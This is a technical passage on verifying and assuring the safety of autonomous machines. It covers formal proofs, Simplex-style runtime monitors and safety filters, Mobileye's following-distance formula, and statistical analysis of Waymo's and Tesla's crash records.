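Fisher and colleagues report that model checkers have handled full-scale communication protocols, air traffic control systems and wheel brakes. According to Zheng and colleagues, tools for neural networks can now handle networks as large as those machines use for control and perception. These results do not extend to complete autonomous systems.

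*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven case studies, including a domestic robot, a drone for inspecting mines and a robot for nuclear plants. One of the most thorough case studies is of a spacecraft that removes debris from orbit. Its robotic arm has to find a good place to grip an object, grasp it and pull it in without a collision.

The software already existed when the verification began. The researchers wrote 20 requirements, covering matters such as where the gripper touches the object and how much force it applies, and translated them into logic. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify the software against requirements. They also added monitors to check the software while it ran, and these detected faults that the researchers introduced on purpose. But experiments on a physical test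 rig showed that hardware limits affected some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

Twenty requirements are manageable, and the arm works on one object at a time with no pedestrians nearby. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems work under tight restrictions on their surroundings, the people they deal with, or both. They expect certified systems that combine learning with explicit reasoning to be more than 20 years away. That estimate grew out of a June 2024 workshop. Language models have since become much better at writing proofs, so at least that part of the work may go faster.

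### Letting a language model write the proof

Writing formal requirements and proofs takes scarce experts a long time. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues called it hopeless to expect a clean, complete specification from running existing algorithms on existing standards. Zheng and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) can do much of this work, provided nobody has to trust them.

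One proposal is a loop in which a model suggests a formal requirement, a program or a proof, and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives the counterexample or the failed step and tries again. A mistaken proof wastes some computing time but does no harm, because the guarantee depends on the checker. One existing tool, TARGET, uses a model to translate traffic regulations into a restricted language, then validates the result and turns it into driving scenarios for tests.

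A checker can't tell whether a requirement says what people meant, however. Suppose a model has to translate the rule that a car must wait for a school bus until the stop arm goes back in. It might write either of these:

□(B arm out → ¬ choose go)

□(B arm out → (¬ choose go W B arm in))

The ban in the first formula lasts only while the car believes the arm is out, so the car may drive on if a truck blocks the view and the software drops that belief. In the second formula, W means "unless", so once the car believes the arm is out, it must not go unless it comes to believe the arm is back in. Both formulas are valid logic, and a car that sets off behind the truck could have a flawless proof that it satisfies the first.

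Zheng and colleagues warn of this kind of error and call for consistency checks, tests and human review to catch it. Their paper sets out a research agenda and gives no figures for how often models mistranslate safety rules or how often reviewers notice. Reviewers may find the error more easily in a concrete scene than in a formula. Here, a simulated truck parked between the car and the bus would reveal it.

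## Can a monitor keep it safe while it runs?

A proof made before use applies to the program and surroundings that engineers modeled. A runtime monitor instead checks the machine's actual state many times a second and overrides the software when a command could lead to an accident. Nobody has to prove anything about that software, so the method works with neural networks and stays valid when the software changes. When a 2025 update made Waymo's cars set off past stopped school buses, a separate monitor could have kept them stopped if it had detected the stop arm.

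### Two controllers and a monitor

Many runtime monitors follow a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A capable controller does the job and may be too complex to verify. A simple controller does little more than bring the machine to a safe state, so engineers can verify it. The monitor decides which of the two is in control. At each step:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
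2. The monitor predicts the machine's state one step later if it carries out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The third step requires engineers to know the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety rules at that moment. A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it can no longer stop in time.

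Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs v²/2b = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, so its state is recoverable if it is at least 1 metre from the wall. But if the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking at about 1.2 metres, when the robot could still stop with about 0.2 metres to spare.

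Engineers can write down the recoverable set for one robot and one wall. For more complicated machines, the sets they can compute in advance are often much smaller than the true ones, so the monitor intervenes too early. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the simple controller's manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends in a known safe state. This works better when the surroundings change, but the predictions become less accurate further ahead.

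*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup controller with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevent collisions. Describing the recoverable set is still a bottleneck, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

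The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If the capable controller regains control too early, it may repeat the command that caused the switch, and control will flip back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the simple controller in charge long enough for the machine to stabilise.

Since 2014, some F-16 fighters have carried a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the pilot as the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed to detect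 only that the jet was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch replaces the capable controller's command entirely. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_c‖² over all commands u that keep the next state recoverable

where u_c is the capable controller's command.

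Suppose the warehouse robot is 1.25 metres from the wall, still moving at 2 m/s, and its controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the robot would need 1.10 metres to stop but have only about 1.05. A switch would brake at the full 2 m/s². A filter would let the robot accelerate at 0.47 m/s², the highest value that still leaves room to stop.

This filter would still have to brake hard on the next step. Designers therefore usually limit how quickly a machine may use up its safety margin, so that braking starts gently. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers, but that filters generally need more computing power than switching does. A fixed manoeuvre is also easier to verify and understand. The F-16's system has only one manoeuvre, which pilots liked partly because it matched their training.

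### How far behind the next car?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, propose a set of driving rules called responsibility-sensitive safety. They aim for a car that never causes an accident. They don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. To define what counts as causing an accident, they turn the legal duty of care into formulas. The formula for following another car can serve as a switching condition.

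In the worst case they consider, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates during its response time, and only then starts to brake. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this is negative.

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time.
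- b is the braking that the rear car can guarantee.
- B is the hardest braking it assumes the front car is capable of.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

This is close to the two-second rule. While the gap is larger than d, the driving software can do anything within its acceleration limit. Once the gap falls below d, the car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second, and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. When several cars are nearby, the monitor can work out a limit for each and apply the strictest.

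The result depends heavily on the braking assumptions. The last column of the table shows the speed at which the rear car would hit the front car if it had left a gap of only 40.4 metres.

| What is really true | Gap needed | Impact speed with a 40.4 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 40.4 m | No collision |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 23 km/h |
| The front car hits something and stops dead | 65.4 m | 51 km/h |
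| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | 41 km/h |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 38 km/h |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m | 53 km/h |

A car cannot measure the brakes of the car ahead, and its own may be worn, hot or wet. Assuming the worst about everyone would be safe but impractical. If B, the assumed maximum braking of the vehicle ahead, is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values.

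In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated the gap for cars travelling at 25 m/s under a wide range of braking conditions. The gap was 1.4 metres for a car with excellent brakes behind one with very poor ones, and 727 metres for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. They also found that the original formula misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. If b is 8 and B is 4 in the example above, the formula gives a gap of zero, but the cars would touch while braking unless they started at least about 1.9 metres apart.

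Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as flat dry road or hills with ice patches, and proving a safe gap for each. The car has to work out which domain it is in. It might switch to a cautious one before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street, since a child may follow. The car can still choose the wrong domain, even though the proof for each one is solid.

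### When may a monitor use learned software?

A monitor can't enforce a following distance from a car or obstacle it doesn't detect. Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and geometry instead of machine learning. The detector provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. If the driving software misses such an obstacle, the monitor stops the car. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it also stops the car for obstacles that are not in the way.

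*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use lane positions from the car's machine-learning software, a use that safety standards normally prohibit. The paper proves that this preserves the original guarantee if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector receives information from the other. The monitor may not use a component that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor. With lane positions, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further to the side.

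Bansal and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. They made the driving software miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times per situation.

| | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

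When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car did not reach its destination with either monitor, because each run ended once the car had braked to a stop. In a test in another simulator, nuPlan, the monitor passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could change the car's route, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still or move away, that no sensor fails and that lane detection is correct, so it would not cover a child running into the street. Synergistic Simplex is also somewhat worse than the older Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose that a lane error alone causes unsafe driving half the time, that a missed obstacle does so 80% of the time without a monitor, and that a lane error misleads Synergistic Simplex's monitor half the time. When both detectors fail, the car drives unsafely in 90% of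 cases without a monitor, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with Synergistic Simplex.

Simultaneous failures of the lane and obstacle detectors may not be rare. The definition of independence allows the detectors to share an earlier stage or the same camera images, so low sun could affect both.

### Driving safely to the wrong place

A car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still enter a closed freeway lane, as several Waymo cars did. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor for such errors. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision, enter a restricted zone, or become unable to reach its checkpoints and destination on its remaining fuel budget.

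One experiment put faulty high-level commands into a simple highway simulator and ran each method 108 times. The car completed its mission in 44% of runs, both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. With the new monitor, it completed its mission in 73% of runs, give or take 8 percentage points. Restricted-zone violations fell from 0.31 to 0.15 per run. In a smaller test with a learned controller, success rose from 28% to 75%.

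In all 30 of the new monitor's failed runs, the fallback started but did not prevent the failure. It kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which often didn't help in dense traffic. Driving safety also failed in 24 of the 30. Better prediction might have prevented some of these failures, but most seem to have needed a better fallback.

### Editing a stream of commands

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can drop a command, delay it or insert one of its own. The safety rule is a hybrid automaton, a model that combines distinct modes, such as accelerating and cruising, with equations for how speed and distance change in each. The controller sends commands once a second, and the equations let the monitor predict a violation that would occur between commands and act before it happens.

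Their test was a single simulated run of adaptive cruise control. The car had to stay more than 10 metres behind another car travelling at a steady 50 km/h, but its faulty controller kept accelerating. Without the monitor, the gap fell below 10 metres. With it, the run went as follows:

| Time | What the monitor did |
|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Held back a command to accelerate, because the gap was under 100 m |
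| 1.29 s | Let the car accelerate once the gap had reached 100 m |
| 5.22 s | Inserted a command to hold the speed |
| 9.00 s | Dropped another command to accelerate |
| 10.67 s | Inserted a command to slow down |

After 15 seconds the gap was about 56 metres. The monitor took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, which is fast enough for this use. But one run behind a car at constant speed shows little about real traffic. The rule is also weak, so even perfect enforcement may not keep the car safe. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the following-distance formula with the earlier braking values requires about 23 metres.

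Some rules are impossible to enforce. Sarwar and colleagues require that from every permitted state, at least one available command leads to another permitted state, which is much the same condition as recoverability. The necessary calculations are also possible for only some types of hybrid automaton.

### Checking itself against its certificate

A machine can wear out, or its surroundings can change, until the evidence behind its approval no longer applies. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the machine check for this itself. It would carry a self model of its parts and their current condition, and a safety model of the limits within which a regulator approved it. Runtime monitors would compare the two, and a decision-making program would then choose whether to continue.

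Their example is a drone that must send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. In logic, the requirement is

□◇≤1 send(status, user)

where the diamond means "within one second" and the box, as before, means "at every moment". The self model says that the antenna is working if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the drone's health checks find a damaged antenna, a monitor warns that the drone may have broken the requirement. Strictly, the damage shows only that sending, receiving or both have failed, so the program has to find out which. If the drone can still send, it may continue. If not, it can look for another way to send, or make an emergency landing.

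The term "self-certification" overstates what Fisher and colleagues propose. The machine would only detect that it has left, or is about to leave, the conditions it was approved for; it would not approve itself for new ones. Engineers would initially write the monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety documents is too hard. The proposal includes no trial on a real machine.

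The approach also depends on self-diagnosis. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the fault is easy to detect. A sensor that reports on time but with wrong values is harder to catch, and the self model may still list it as healthy. The safety model, like a conditional certificate, contains only the limits that somebody thought to write down.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

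A Simplex monitor protects against bad commands, but not against bad information that it shares with the controller. Suppose a car's controller and monitor use the same estimate of the road's grip, and that estimate misses ice that has cut the available braking to 2 m/s². The monitor will approve a gap of 40.4 metres when the car needs 95.5. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could test its brakes from time to time to measure the available braking.

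Shared causes of failure weaken a monitor just as they weaken a backup network. Suppose the controller misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 in a million. But if 10% of the controller's misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor, both miss about 1 in 92,000. Making the monitor ten times as reliable in the other cases improves this only to 1 in 99,000. Giving the monitor a different type of sensor would help far more, because fewer causes would make both fail.

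A monitor and the controller it checks can also fail together if they share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one ends the protection. *Certified Control* (2021) treats a monitor as a trusted base only if designers isolate it properly and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. The second condition is hard to meet in a home, where a monitor that keeps a robot arm from hitting anything would still let it hand a knife to a baby.

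### Interventions nobody needed

Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late the system should act. The resulting rule was that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground.

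The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. A car is between the two. If it brakes hard unnecessarily at 72 km/h, a driver 10 metres behind has half a second before reaching the point where the car started braking.

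Tsai and Hariri also tested their monitor in runs without faulty commands. It rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. Even a 1% rejection rate could be a nuisance in a robotaxi that makes many decisions on every trip.

### When stopping is the hazard

The simple controller has to bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues observe that a ground vehicle can stop in a safe location, while an aeroplane may have to circle and a spacecraft may need a safe orbit. A stopped car is safe only if other traffic can avoid it. The following-distance formula doesn't address this, because it makes drivers behind the car responsible for their own gaps, so the robotaxis that stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads could have satisfied it.

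Moving out of the way can also be unsafe. A Cruise robotaxi, for example, pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. A monitor therefore needs more than one fallback and enough information to choose between them, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

Designers could count a state as recoverable only if the car can still reach a safe place to stop. Suppose a car that loses its main sensors can drive another 300 metres on its backups. If the main sensors failed in the first half of a 600-metre bridge with no shoulder, the car could not reach the far end. A strict monitor would have to keep the car off the bridge. A company that wants to use the bridge needs better backup sensors, or evidence that the main ones fail so rarely that the risk is acceptable.

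## How much operating experience shows that it is safe?

One way to show that a machine rarely fails is to operate it and count its failures. Counting requires no model of the machine or its surroundings, and it includes failures caused by hazards that no engineer listed. But learning much about rare outcomes such as deaths takes a very long record, and by then the machine has usually changed.

### Three divided by the rate

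Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the car therefore needs about

n = 3/p

miles without a failure. For a rate below one per million miles, that is 3 million miles. If one failure happens along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million miles, and with two it rises to 6.3 million.

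Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above p. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below p, because that probability also depends on prior beliefs about the car.

Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. To show a death rate 20% below the human one, allowing for some deaths, the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles.

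Waymo's robotaxis now drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, a distance that once seemed too great for a test programme to cover.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

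| Crashes in which | Waymo | Human benchmark, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |

Three is a small count, and chance could have made it lower or higher. Allowing for that, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%, which is still very large.

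The record is much less informative about deaths. Even if nobody had died, 271.3 million miles would only put an upper limit of about 1.1 per 100 million miles on the death rate, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, none considered Waymo's fault. In two, a human driver or rider hit an empty Waymo from behind. The third was probably the August collision in Dallas reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), which happened after the record ends.

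With two fatal crashes, the bound rises to 2.3 per 100 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides a fair human figure for comparison. It implies that human drivers in four of these urban areas are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways. This rate is higher than the 1.09 because it counts a fatal crash between two cars once for each car. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes on average. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence suggests that Waymo's rate is lower but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

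### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers published the method behind these comparisons in a journal, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The method has four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates, for passenger vehicles on surface streets only.
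2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo's fleet is in the position of one of those drivers.
3. Increase the number of injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. The researchers make no such correction for airbag or serious crashes.
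4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

The choice of area can matter more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urbanised area, including its quieter parts, and is not corrected for unreported crashes. These two differences probably explain much of the gap. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the rate Teoh and colleagues found.

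Teoh and colleagues dealt with the reporting problem differently. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo had 64 such crashes in its first 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, the rate for all the crashes counted was only 35% lower, and in Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though the Austin result is based on two crashes.

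Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

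Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag are down too, by 82%.

A lower rate than the average driver's is also weak evidence of how well a car could drive, because the average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted people. Teoh and colleagues write that beating this average does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

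### Who hits whom

Most of Waymo's remaining crashes seem to be other people's mistakes. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter read the company's descriptions of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
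| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo, or across its path | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

The descriptions are Waymo's own, and a car that is hit from behind can still be partly at fault. In at least one case the Waymo had stopped illegally, and in a couple of others it may have braked for something that wasn't there. Waymo's crash-type figures fit this pattern. Its injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below.

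One of the crashes without contact happened in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US Route 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The two passengers complained of back pain.

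This crash is missing from the comparison because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. The rule is fair in one sense, since police data don't list untouched vehicles either. But if robotaxis stop in odd places more often than human drivers do, the rule leaves out more of the harm caused by robotaxis than by human drivers.

### Do the old miles still count?

The formula n = 3/p assumes that the car doesn't change, but Waymo updates its software often. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the mileage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the car ran the same version of the software.

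Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Its fleet has also grown so fast that most of its miles are recent, with roughly a third of the total driven in the first half of 2026. The results have been steady between Waymo's update at 170 million miles and its update at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The reduction in serious crashes was 92% in the first and 94% in the second, and the reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both. By these percentages, the number of serious crashes stayed at about three while the fleet added some 100 million miles, although Waymo may not yet have every police report.

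That answers the worry that today's cars are worse on average than those of 2023, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about next week's update. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet has two or three injury crashes a week, so engineers would notice fairly soon if an update doubled that rate. Serious crashes happen about once every five months. If an update made them ten times as common, there would be one every two weeks or so, and several people might be badly hurt before anyone could be sure that the rate had risen.

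### What an average hides

Rare situations such as road works barely affect an overall crash rate. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes through road works, and that Waymo's cars had injury crashes there at 100 times the human benchmark rate. This would add about ten crashes to the whole record, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81%.

A clean record in the road works would also prove little. They would account for only about 27,000 miles, and by the 3/p rule, driving that far without an injury crash would give an upper bound of 111 injury crashes per million miles, about 29 times the human average. Crash statistics from so few miles can't establish that a car behaves safely in closed lanes or beside school buses.

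These figures also don't show how safe the cars are on roads outside the comparison. Waymo's figures leave out freeways, where about 22% of human drivers' reported crashes happen in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, so they don't contradict California's decision in November to bar the cars from freeways. The cities in the record also get little snow.

Crash rates leave out some harms because they don't involve a crash. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asking it to make companies report blocked emergency vehicles, sudden stops, traffic violations and incidents around school buses. Waymo points out that its figures include collisions with its own stopped cars, but those collisions are only part of the problem.

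### How Tesla's comparison can mislead

The same letter, which Senator Blumenthal also signed, concerns Tesla's claims about Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes". Drawing on an investigation by Reuters, the senators object to four choices behind such figures:

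- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with all the cars on American roads, which are much older on average.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the five seconds before. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.
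- It relied on data that cars send automatically, and a car whose transmitter breaks in a severe crash may send nothing.

An invented example shows how these choices add up. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and that over some distance ordinary cars have 100 crashes that require towing, 40 of which set off an airbag. Comparing Tesla's 40 airbag crashes with the other cars' 100 towing crashes makes FSD look 60% safer. If newer cars of any make have 20% fewer such crashes, Tesla's count falls to 32. If a tenth of those are left out because the driver took over more than five seconds before the crash, the count falls to about 29, and FSD appears to prevent 71% of crashes despite having no effect.

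None of this shows that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving, and a fair comparison might still show that it is safer. Outsiders can't make that comparison, because Tesla withholds most details of its crash reports and the regulator doesn't require companies to disclose mileage. FSD also works under a driver's supervision, so even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together and couldn't show how safely the software would drive a robotaxi alone.

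Axios (2026) noted in August that there is no common standard for judging companies' safety claims. Waymo's figures are easier to check than Tesla's, mainly because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and lists which federal crash reports it counted.

### Counting smaller things

Developers can learn faster from leading indicators that occur more often than serious crashes, such as minor collisions, hard braking, near misses and broken traffic rules. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. That distance is far too short to reveal much about the rate of deaths.

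An indicator of harm is useful only if it rises and falls with that harm. Cars with very cautious software may often be hit gently from behind but cause few serious injuries. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software, are a popular indicator with a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. A company could reduce the number by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

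Driving into a closed lane is probably a better indicator than crashes. It happens often enough to measure, and it puts workers in danger even when nobody is hurt. Tracking it would have revealed the problem with Waymo's freeway driving while the crash figures looked excellent.

### Starting with some evidence

Road miles are rarely the only evidence of a vehicle's safety. Engineers may also have verified a simple runtime monitor, run simulations or gained experience with similar machines. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with the driving record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

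Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. An assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." Of all the probability distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst case has only two possibilities. With probability θ the car just meets its goal, a death rate of ε, and otherwise it is very slightly worse than the rate p that the company wants to claim. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

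θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The record only has to double the odds, roughly, and 69 million miles are enough. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 9 needs much more:

| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human |
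|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The middle row, which applies the same formula, comes out almost exactly where Kalra and Paddock did.

To claim a fatality rate of 0.41 per 100 million miles, the assessor with 90% confidence needs about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion if there has been one. A car that met its goal would have been very unlikely to have that death, so the method no longer treats the car as likely to have met it. The assessment of Waymo's record therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor counts a fatal crash in which another driver ran into the back of an empty robotaxi.

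The method also partly answers how many miles a car must drive after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor's original confidence was in the old version and only part of it carries over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds something similar when an unchanged car moves to new surroundings. Miles from the old setting help, but the benefit levels off as they accumulate.

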